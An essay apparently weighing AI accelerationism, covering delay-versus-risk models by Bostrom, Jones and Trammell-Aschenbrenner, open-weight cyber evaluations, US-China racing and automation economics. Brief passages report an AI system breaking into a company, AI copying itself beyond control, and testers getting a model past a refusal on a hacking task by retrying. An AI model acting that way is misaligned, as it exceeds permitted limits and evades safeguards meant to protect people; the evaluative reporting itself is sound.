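| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
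| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The yearly falls in risk are proportional, so a 10% fall takes a 20% risk down to 18%. When safety work achieves almost nothing, there is usually no point in waiting for it, and when it goes very fast, a short wait is enough. The longest waits are for large risks that researchers can reduce slowly but steadily. Someone who cares less about distant years should also wait longer, since most of the benefit is centuries away. For a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, a 3% annual discount rate raises the best wait from zero to 29 years. The best wait returns to zero if life after the launch would be twice as good.

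Bostrom's model overstates the deaths during a short delay by more than three times, because it simplifies 40 years of remaining life to a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. Most people die old, and only 0.73% of the world's population dies in a given year. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, using 0.73% in the formula instead of 2.5% lengthens the best wait from eight months to nearly twelve years. Twelve years is too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older, but the best wait would still be several years. With this correction, launching is still clearly better than giving up forever, but the case for keeping delays short is weaker than it appears from Bostrom's table.

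The more detailed versions of the model let the rate of safety progress change over time. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because researchers can then study that system and use it in their work. He advises reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This requires someone who can pause just when competition is fiercest, and Bostrom acknowledges that the leading developers are only a few months apart. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving work into secret programmes or letting better hardware accumulate so that progress is explosive when the pause ends. He says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

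Bostrom's calculation also deliberately leaves out everyone who hasn't been born. It therefore omits what matters most to readers who think the end of humanity would be worse than eight billion separate deaths, a perspective Bostrom set aside for later work. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, called the paper's accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, and in Bostrom's model older people should be among the more impatient, since they are more likely to die while waiting. Older people may care about their grandchildren, but Bostrom replies that younger people care about their parents and grandparents, so the two roughly cancel out.

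Advances in ordinary medicine could also change the answer. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. Waiting fifty years would then carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does today. Speeding up medical research, including with specialised AI, would therefore reduce the risk of dying while waiting for general AI.

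### Why longer lives count for more than riches

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, studied how much risk people should accept for faster growth. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra money stops improving people's lives. A thousand dollars can transform a poor farmer's life, but a billionaire wouldn't notice it. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with a number, γ. Doubling someone's spending halves the value to them of an extra dollar when γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter when γ is 2. When γ is above 1, there is also a limit to how good money can make a life.

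In the first model in Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, society runs a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by g and brings a probability δ of killing everyone. Jones writes v for the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States it is about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000. It is best to keep the AI running until

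v = g / δ.

Suppose that g is 10% and δ is 1%. Another year of running the AI then raises consumption by 10%, while the added risk of extinction is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption (δ times v, which starts at 6), so the year is worth having. As people get richer, they value life more relative to extra consumption, and they should stop when v reaches 10. If γ is 1, v rises so slowly that they run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, with a total risk of 4%. If δ is 2% instead, they should never switch the AI on, because a year's risk is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption and the gain is only 10%. The result therefore depends heavily on δ, and Jones calls his two values for it "completely made up".

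In his second model, adopting AI carries a one-off risk of extinction. In some versions, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting in each case.

| What AI brings | γ ≈ 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% yearly growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
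| 10% yearly growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, infinite wealth is barely worth more than fast growth, because people are already close to the maximum well-being that wealth can provide. Longer life is worth far more, since an extra century doesn't lose its value the way an extra million dollars does. Much of the case for a large gamble therefore depends on medicine. An accelerationist who promises only abundance has a much weaker argument, at least to people who are already comfortable. Jones points out that poorer people would reasonably take bigger risks to become richer.

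Caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI also reduces mortality. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%, as "Astronomical Waste" would suggest. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk at that lower rate rises to 91%, because future generations would live longer too and, with the birth rate fixed as Jones assumes, their numbers would keep growing. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

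All these limits compare using AI with never using it. If people could have the same long lives after a ten-year wait, at a lower risk, the 29% would no longer be a reason to use AI now. Jones himself says it may be best to wait until nobody can reduce the risk any further, and only then apply calculations like his. Houlden's follow-up on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), extended the model to allow pauses. In August 2025 a correction to the post reported that a coding error had hidden some cases in which a pause was the best choice.

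Jones's 2023 models also leave out the option of spending money on safety. He values an American life at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. That is more than annual US GDP per person, which suggests that rich societies should pay a great deal for safety before either gambling on AI or giving up its benefits. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, lists a newer paper of his on how much to spend.

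### Can faster growth make humanity safer?

Bostrom and Jones both assume that moving faster brings benefits but increases risk. Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, argue that this trade-off is often not real. If some existing technology is dangerous, halting progress is dangerous too. At a constant 0.1% risk of catastrophe a year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand.

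Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, write δ for the risk per year, as Jones does, and A for the level of technology. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−X), where X is the total of all the yearly risks. If each level of technology has its own level of danger, then

X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA.

The rate of progress, dA/dt, is in the denominator, so doubling it halves the time humanity spends at each level of A, and therefore halves the risk at that level. If terrorists become able to engineer a pandemic before doctors can stop one, a ten-year gap between the two is less dangerous than a thirty-year gap.

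They add that richer societies will pay more for safety. In their main model, technology grows more dangerous over time, but people also become richer and care less about extra consumption. The yearly risk rises at first, then falls once people spend enough on protection. This pattern is called a Kuznets curve, and growth makes the fall come sooner. In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if γ is above 1, because otherwise people never spend enough of their wealth on safety.

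In their worked example, the gain from speed is modest. If the present risk is 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival. Suddenly advancing technology by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

When applied to AI, this argument's main weakness is that it holds only if the sources of danger and the means of protection speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which dangerous technology speeds up while safety improves on its own timetable, and acceleration can then reduce the chance of survival to zero. AI could easily resemble the counterexample. Alignment researchers need time to understand a new kind of system, and legislatures don't pass laws faster when a model finishes training early. If a ten-year leap in AI alone made a catastrophe during its introduction just over one percentage point more likely, it would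 cancel the whole gain from the worked example.

The argument also changes if the danger comes from introducing a technology rather than living with it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this by making the yearly risk proportional to (dA/dt)^ζ, where ζ measures how sharply the danger rises with speed. If policy doesn't change, faster progress lowers total risk when ζ is below 1, makes no difference when ζ is exactly 1, as in Jones's models, and raises total risk when ζ is above 1. The fear of losing control of a new AI system is mostly about introducing it. If developers who hurry also test less, ζ is probably above 1, though nobody has estimated its value. Even when ζ is above 1, good policy can make faster progress safer, and in the Trammell-Aschenbrenner model it often does.

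But policy may not be good. In a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and will keep doing so however rich they become. This seems right and is especially relevant to AI, where fear of China is the US government's main reason for moving fast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy would overturn their result, and cite research finding that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes.

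They also warn readers not to use the paper against regulation. Growth helps in their model partly because it leads people to regulate dangerous technology severely sooner, and they name Andreessen's manifesto as a possible example of a view they don't support. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), their revised version, concludes that the growth rate which minimises risk is usually above zero and may well be high. That is a strong argument against stopping technology altogether, but it doesn't support developing AI as fast as possible, because growth above some rate could still increase the risk.

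### How large are the benefits so far?

The models assume lives of 1,400 years, a halved death rate or growth of 10% a year. AI has produced real benefits, but nothing close to any of these yet.

In medicine, AI has mostly sped up the early stages of research. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts in minutes the shapes of proteins that used to take months or years to work out in a laboratory. AI-designed drugs have also begun to show results in patients. In 2025 Nature Medicine published a 71-patient trial of rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed with generative AI to treat a deadly lung disease. Over twelve weeks, patients on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost about 20. This is encouraging, but the trial was small and short, and it didn't show that anyone lived longer.

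The early stages of drug development were never the slowest part. Developing a drug usually takes more than ten years, most candidates that enter human trials fail, and even very clever designers can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. AI has advanced much faster in mathematics, where a computer can check a finished proof. Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of general AI would reduce death rates quickly, because trials take time and treatments spread slowly around the world.

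Growth shows a similar gap. To give AI the benefit of the doubt, Jones chose a rate of 10% a year, five times the American average over the past 150 years. The US economy grew by roughly 2% in 2025. That doesn't refute growth forecasts for much more capable systems, just as the absence of an AI catastrophe so far doesn't refute forecasts of one. But the largest numbers on both sides of the calculation are still predictions.

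The slow trials also reduce the harm done by delaying AI. If researchers already have more promising drugs than they can test, slowing frontier AI by a year will delay cures by less than a year, particularly if they can keep using existing models. If a one-year slowdown delayed cures by three months, and AI would eventually prevent half of all deaths, the slowdown would lead to about 7.5 million additional deaths. That would be a terrible loss, but reducing extinction risk by 0.09 percentage points would outweigh it, even counting only people now alive.

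## Is AI safer when many developers compete?

Many accelerationists deny that they are trading safety for speed. In their view, developers make AI safe by releasing it and fixing what goes wrong, and competition protects people from anyone who would use AI to dominate them. They add that publishing models lets outsiders find faults, and that if America slowed down, China would end up in charge. These arguments partly conflict, because publishing a model makes it harder to fix, and if America won the race outright, it would have no rival to restrain it.

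### Learning from accidents, as with cars

Jensen Huang likes to compare AI with the car. He says people once saw cars as killers of children, but society adapted by building sidewalks and crosswalks and by keeping children from playing in the street (Boak, *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*, 2026). He has also argued that technology can become safer as it advances, and that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" instead of hypothetical harm (Hong, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, 2026).

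Cars did become much safer. US traffic deaths fell from about 24 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1921 to 5.5 in 1966 and about 1.3 in 2023. The fall before 1966 gives Huang some support, because Congress passed no general car safety law until that year. But states had long licensed drivers and enforced traffic rules, and many drivers didn't wear seat belts until the law required it. The history of cars is therefore a poor argument for Huang's claim that AI needs no new laws. He made that claim in September at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce, as Stanciuc reported in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (2026).

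Engineers could learn from car crashes because each one harmed few people and left a wreck to examine. If the brakes were faulty, the maker could recall the model. Even so, more than 3.5 million Americans have died on the roads. People learn more slowly when the harm is hard to see. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s. It harmed children's brains, but governments took decades to ban it, partly because no parent could trace a child's lower test score to exhaust fumes.

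Software can also fail on many machines at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff around the world still had to repair machines by hand. Copies of an AI model share their flaws too, so a failure could reach millions of users before anyone had studied the first case. CrowdStrike's customers recovered within days or weeks, but nobody could count on recovering from an engineered virus that someone had made with an AI's help, or from an AI system that had copied itself beyond its developer's control.

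Most AI errors so far have been small enough to learn from. A user notices a false answer, or an agent deletes the wrong files, and the developer improves the next version. In September Nvidia released software for confining AI agents, which it said could have stopped OpenAI's models from breaking into the AI company Hugging Face. Huang describes this process of correction, but it is weak evidence about much more capable systems, because a developer can repair a fault only if people notice it while they still control the system.

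Huang is more cautious than his slogans suggest. In August he said that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control, as Dina recalls in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026). In September he advised them to hold products back until they know the products are safe, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). This is sensible, but a company that follows this advice can't use the release to find out whether its product is safe. It needs tests beforehand, and someone has to decide which results are good enough, a decision Huang would leave to the company.

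Amodei told the Dreamforce audience his own car story, in which a company that believes it has the best safety record looks at that record again after another carmaker has brake trouble. Competitors can learn from each other's accidents this way, but only if they hear about them. Companies don't always volunteer bad news, so learning by use may itself need laws that make them report it.

### Can rival AIs keep one another in check?

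Accelerationists often fear a monopoly on AI more than AI itself. If one government or company controlled the only superintelligent system, it might be able to watch everyone, defeat any army and make its rule permanent. If many people had such systems, they would stop anyone who tried to take over. People outside the movement share the fear of monopoly. Slashdot reports that Altman thinks the public is right to be afraid of AI, partly because a few powerful companies might impose their views on the world.

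Competition limits some kinds of power. A customer who dislikes one chatbot can switch to another. No modern state has held all of Europe, partly because other states allied against each attempt. But the wars that preserved this balance killed tens of millions of people.

A balance of power also does not protect against harm that one actor can cause alone. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe by accident. If the accidents are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, with ten developers and about 63% with a hundred. Suppose also that a single developer would have a 5% chance of becoming a tyrant, and that having ten developers would reduce the chance of tyranny to 0.5%. Moving from one developer to ten then raises the overall danger from about 6% to 10%. If each developer's chance of an accident were only 0.1%, the same move would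 reduce the danger from about 5% to 1.5%. These numbers are invented, but the case for many developers depends on accidents being unlikely, and accelerationists and their critics disagree about whether they are.

The rival systems would also have to stay about equally strong. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) discusses a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. A lead of a few months might then become a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first developer to get there would gain that much. If they are right, a balance of power is more likely to last.

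It would also help if rival systems had different faults. In July a White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology to develop its Kimi models, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. If the accusation is correct, Kimi may have inherited some of the blind spots of Anthropic's models, which would make it worse at catching their mistakes.

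Even AIs that do exactly what their owners want could leave people with little power. A firm that lets AI run its purchasing can undercut one that waits for a manager to approve each order. An army that lets AI choose targets can react faster than one that doesn't. Each owner has a good reason to hand over a little more control, until people control very little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include this loss of power among five catastrophic risks from AI. Competition drives it, so more competitors would probably make it worse.

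None of this makes a monopoly attractive. Hundreds of airlines compete under common safety rules, and AI developers could do the same. A regulator of AI might abuse its position, but it would have far less power than the sole owner of a superintelligence.

### What does an open model add to the danger?

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter the models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes several benefits. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work and rely on a version that no company can take away. Researchers can do safety work that is impossible without the weights. Open models can also be much cheaper. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's closed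 Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while the open V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, cost $0.28.

Openness helps people inspect AI models less than it helps them inspect ordinary software. A programmer can read published code and spot a mistake, although Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption code, went unreported for two years. A model's weights are billions or trillions of numbers, and researchers understand only a little of what they mean. Researchers can run experiments on an open model that outsiders can't run on a closed one, but they can't tell what the model will do just by reading its weights.

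A company that publishes a model's weights loses control of the copies. It can't monitor their users, ban any of them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, as it could if the model were closed. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but others can often undo that training. When V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got it to comply without undoing any training, by trying again a few times. Learning from accidents works worst for open models because nobody can recall them.

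Supporters of open models reply that critics should look at *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds little risk if library books explain it too. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a version of this test in 2024. It requires a critic to name a particular threat, establish what attackers can already do and how well people can defend themselves, and then estimate how much risk the model adds.

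In July 2026, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published their findings on Moonshot's Kimi K3 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. TechInformed reported that K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model before it, reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards didn't block offensive work, according to The Decoder. But AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so K3 would probably do worse against a well-defended company.

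How much risk K3 adds depends on which models it is compared with. It got six steps further than GLM-5.2, and the later steps are harder. Compared with the best closed models, it adds no new ability. But someone who attacks a hospital with a closed model may trip a safeguard or lose their account, which won't happen if they run K3 on a private server. The closed models are a fair baseline only for attackers who can easily get round their safeguards.

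Moonshot's next release was a bigger step. The company cut hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The cut lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. K3 had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and released the model with the rest on 4 November. Leaving knowledge out is harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because the model doesn't have the knowledge to unlock, but someone with the right data could still train it further.

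Kimi K3.1 Pro's size is a small obstacle to misuse. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model has 3 trillion parameters. At that size, even a heavily compressed copy needs more than a terabyte of memory. Ordinary home computers can't run it, but criminals can rent servers that can.

K3.1 Pro therefore makes attackers a good deal more capable than K3 did. Whether it has led to more harm is unknown, because defenders can use the same model to find their own weaknesses and nobody has counted the attacks that would not have happened without it.

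The marginal-risk test can also mislead when people apply it to one release at a time. If each open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each one passes, and after ten releases attackers have a model that nobody would have approved in a single step. Comparing each model with what was available on some fixed date would be better.

AISI's work suggests that it is also useful to measure how long defenders have to prepare. AISI found that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. During that time, companies can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get similar models without the safeguards.

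### If America slows down, does China win?

Andreessen shares Trump's worry about China. He wrote in a 2023 essay that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". The worry is that very capable AI will give its owner a decisive advantage, and that the Chinese government would use it to entrench authoritarian rule at home and abroad.

China is not far behind in models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, and the strongest open models are mostly Chinese. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of an American closed model, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), but it was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on a broad capability index. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of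 65.7% on one coding test, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These comparisons leave out models that American companies have built but not released, so the real gap may be larger.

America's lead in computing is much bigger. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15%. Chinese developers may get around part of the shortage. Axios reported that the White House official who accused Moonshot of distillation also thought it had probably trained on Nvidia chips, and that the Commerce Department was investigating possible breaches of its export rules.

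If America is six months ahead and slows to two thirds of its present speed, while China doesn't slow at all, China would catch up in a year and a half. But China might not be able to keep its present speed. In Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex* (2026), Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, described the relationship as "teacher-student" because Chinese open models learn from American ones. He saw this as a reason to be confident that America will stay ahead. If he is right, though, a slowdown in America would also slow China, and America would have trouble getting far ahead by speeding up.

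Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. In this version of their table, America's payoff comes first and China's second.

| | China holds back | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| America holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| America races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

America does better by racing whatever China does. Racing gives America a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if China races too. China can reason in the same way, so both race and get 2, although both would have preferred to hold back and get 3.

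Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing is more dangerous, even for the winner, than these payoffs suggest. If the danger lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 2 and of racing together from 2 to 1, racing is still the best response to a rival who races, but holding back becomes the best response to a rival who holds back. Each country would then want reassurance that the other would hold back, which an agreement with inspections might provide. They accept that racing may be justified against a rival who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that racing makes the rival more likely to race.

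*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three risks. America might race and lose. Haste might leave America and its rival with AI that nobody can control. And a country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to attack first. Such fears are harder to settle with AI because inspectors can't count AI capability the way they count missiles. Some analysts worry that AI could locate a country's nuclear submarines and make its deterrent useless. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could prevent even a superintelligence from doing this, but a frightened government might attack before learning whether he is right.

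Rendall and colleagues also say that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". This judgement about China's intentions could be wrong or go out of date. Moonshot is plainly trying to keep up with American products, but that doesn't mean the Chinese government has staked everything on superintelligence. If the judgement is right, an all-out American effort to beat China to superintelligence could prompt China to start racing.

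The China argument also conflicts with the argument for a balance of power. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Such a programme could put the most powerful technology in the world under one government's control. Accelerationists who fear tyranny should find that alarming, even if they trust the government in power.

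### Speeding up defence first

In 2002 Bostrom proposed that people should try to change the order in which technologies arrive, holding back those that raise existential risk and speeding up those that reduce it. He called this *differential technological development*. Accelerationists and campaigners for a halt, by contrast, both tend to talk as though all technology moved at a single speed. Order matters because, for example, a vaccine is far more useful if it exists before an outbreak than if it arrives a year later. In AI, the proposal would mean more work on understanding and controlling models, and less on making them more capable until understanding and control catch up. It can still make sense if technologies are inevitable, because it doesn't require anyone to prevent one forever.

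Buterin proposed d/acc in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. The "d" stands mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation and democracy. He agreed with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good, but he didn't expect the pursuit of profit alone to produce the right technologies. His doubt is plausible for defence in particular, since it is hard to charge people for preventing a pandemic. Buterin wanted faster work on vaccines, cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, software with mathematical proofs of security, and tools that help people judge claims online.

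Buterin would also limit some AI development. In January 2025 he suggested making people legally liable for harm that AI causes. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI machines would need weekly approval from several international bodies to keep running. Few other accelerationists would accept such controls. Bostrom's principle doesn't specify who would steer technological development, while Buterin distrusts any single authority and would require several to agree.

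The main difficulty for both is telling defensive technologies from offensive ones. An air filter protects people from viruses and is nearly useless as a weapon, but few technologies are so clearly defensive. A model that finds flaws in software helps companies fix them and thieves exploit them. When Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro, it may also have made the model worse at helping companies test their own networks. Even a purely defensive technology can make war more likely. A country with a perfect missile shield could attack others without fearing retaliation.

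Often the best people can do is give defenders a head start. A few months with a strong model may be enough for a large software company to find the worst flaws in its products and publish fixes. This head start helps a hospital less if it has old computers and no one to install the fixes.

A head start also requires someone to keep the technology from everyone else for a while. This is awkward for d/acc, which aims to combine defence with decentralisation. Publishing K3.1 Pro helped decentralisation, but keeping it closed for another year might have been better for defence. Air filters and vaccines don't create this conflict because they are safe to give to everyone, and d/acc is most convincing for technologies like these.

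## Does AI extend human capability or replace it?

Air filters and vaccines protect people without taking over their work, but AI may take over much of it. Many accelerationists say AI will extend what people can do. Others expect it to replace people, and some welcome that.

### An idea from 1960

The promise that computers will extend human abilities is older than the personal computer. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) described a partnership in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers do the routine work. Licklider, a psychologist who later funded some of the research behind the internet, had recorded how he spent his working day and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think. He once spent hours getting the results of six experiments into comparable form, then saw what they meant in a few seconds. His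 record is weak evidence because it covers only one person, but many office workers would recognise the pattern.

*A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963) gives a definition of augmentation that still works: increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as they need to, and solve it. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts* dates the idea to 1951, when Engelbart, an engineer, imagined people exploring a vast space of information through screens.

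In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) promised every child an endlessly patient AI tutor, every scientist an AI collaborator, and every leader an AI adviser. He thought the advisers might matter most because leaders' decisions affect so many people. In notes on the essay, the scholar Alan Jacobs objected that people also use their intelligence to make weapons and plan wars, so AI would extend those abilities too.

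Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and was an early backer of OpenAI, wrote the 2025 book *Superagency* with the journalist Greg Beato. In its introduction, *What Could Possibly Go Right?*, they ask what will happen to human agency once AI can replace people entirely. They define agency as people's ability to make choices and influence their own lives. They argue that people should hurry to take part in shaping AI, and that trying to slow it down won't help.

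All these writers combine claims that need different evidence. A person may do more with AI than without it, but it doesn't follow that they do better than the AI would alone. A shopkeeper adds up faster with a calculator, though the calculator would be just as accurate in anyone else's hands. The shopkeeper still has a job because adding up is a small part of running a shop. If a machine could also do the rest, the shop would no longer need the shopkeeper, even though they could do more with the machine than without it.

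Licklider conceded that machines would probably outdo the human brain at most things one day, and he presented the partnership between people and computers as an interim stage. A military study group had suggested that people would have about 15 years to use it, but Licklider added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

### The accelerationists who expect replacement

d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, quotes a line that Land wrote in 1994: "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future". The founders of e/acc were more cheerful but also attached little importance to the human species. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* predicts that people will one day look back on human-centred views of intelligence as they now look back on the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth.

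Mechanize makes the most practical version of the argument. Barnett and colleagues accept that AI will help workers for a while, because its abilities are still limited, but they think it will eventually replace them entirely. They compare a person using a better vacuum cleaner with a robot that cleans alone. The person still has to be there, so the work can't grow faster than the supply of cleaners. The robot has no such limit, because a factory could build a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms.

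The example works well for cleaning, since few people care who cleans a room as long as it is clean. Barnett and colleagues extend it to virtually every job, which is less convincing. Chess programs have been stronger than any human for about twenty years, but people still prefer to watch humans play. Some patients will want a human to tell them that they are dying. But this preference protects only some jobs, and probably few that involve spreadsheet work.

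Mechanize is at least candid about wanting to replace workers. The Star's *This AI company wants to take your job* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, describes how technology executives for years told its reporter that they were "augmenting" workers, not automating them, which the reporter took to be a polite lie. But a company can also gain from promising replacement, because investors will pay more for a product that might capture workers' wages than for one that only makes workers faster.

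### A job with ten tasks

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) offers a useful economic framework for examining this disagreement. It treats production as a set of tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. Automation moves tasks from people to machines (the *displacement effect*). It also makes production cheaper, so customers buy more and firms need more people for the remaining tasks (the *productivity effect*). Whether demand for workers rises or falls depends on which effect is larger.

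Suppose an accountant's week consists of ten four-hour tasks, and AI takes over four of them. The same clients now need 24 hours of human work instead of 40. A firm with ten such accountants can manage with six, unless lower prices attract more clients. With 67% more clients, it needs all ten again.

A simplified version of the model shows how likely that is. Let h be the share of tasks left to people, and c the cost of having AI do a task, as a fraction of what the accountant costs. Economists measure how strongly buyers respond to prices by the elasticity of demand, ε. When ε is 2, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 2%. If wages stay the same and the firm passes on all its savings, the demand for accountants' hours, as a multiple of what it was before, is

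h × [h + (1 − h) × c]^(−ε).

The table gives the change in hours when AI does four of the ten tasks.

| Cost of AI compared with the accountant | Fall in price | Weak demand (ε = 0.5) | Medium demand (ε = 1) | Strong demand (ε = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 36% | −25% | −6% | +46% |
| 50% | 20% | −33% | −25% | −6% |
| 90% | 4% | −39% | −38% | −35% |

If AI is only slightly cheaper than the accountants, prices barely fall, so more than a third of the accountants' work disappears even if clients would buy much more at lower prices. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies" and give the example of automated customer service, which replaces the person on the phone without making the service much cheaper or better. Workers may therefore be better off with a very good AI than with a mediocre one, as long as people still do some of the tasks.

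Automation also changes how workers and owners divide income. If AI costs half as much as the accountants, their share of the firm's spending falls from 100% to 75%, whether or not the firm grows. They can still earn more in total. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that wages can rise while labour's share of income falls, because output grows faster than wages. A politician who says that AI is good for workers and another who says that it shifts income to the owners of capital may both be right.

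The calculation assumes that the accountants do the other six tasks as before. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) drop this assumption in *O-Ring Automation*. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, because in some work one weak part ruins the whole. An accountant who still works 40 hours can spend six hours and forty minutes on each remaining task instead of four hours. If clients valued good tax advice most, the firm may now be able to charge more for it, and the accountants' income can rise. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that common measures of a job's "exposure" to AI, which add up its tasks one by one, overstate displacement when the tasks depend on each other.

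It also matters which four tasks AI does. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes research on this by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. If software takes over a clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder and fewer people can do it, so wages may rise while employment falls. If it takes over the most difficult part instead, more people qualify for the job, and employment may rise while wages fall.

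The position of the tasks in the workflow also affects the result. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) accounts for the effort of handing work over between people and AI. If the AI does tasks three to six, the accountant hands the work over once and takes it back once. If it does tasks two, four, six and eight, there are eight handovers, and someone may have to explain or check something at each one. Two jobs with the same share of tasks that AI can do can therefore change by very different amounts.

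### From nine tasks to ten

Gans was responding to Amodei, who said in May 2026 that if AI does 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". In Gans's model, this can happen. Suppose AI does nine of an accountant's ten tasks at a tenth of the cost. Firms then want about 2.8 times as many hours of accountants' work as before if demand is strong, but 77% fewer if it is weak.

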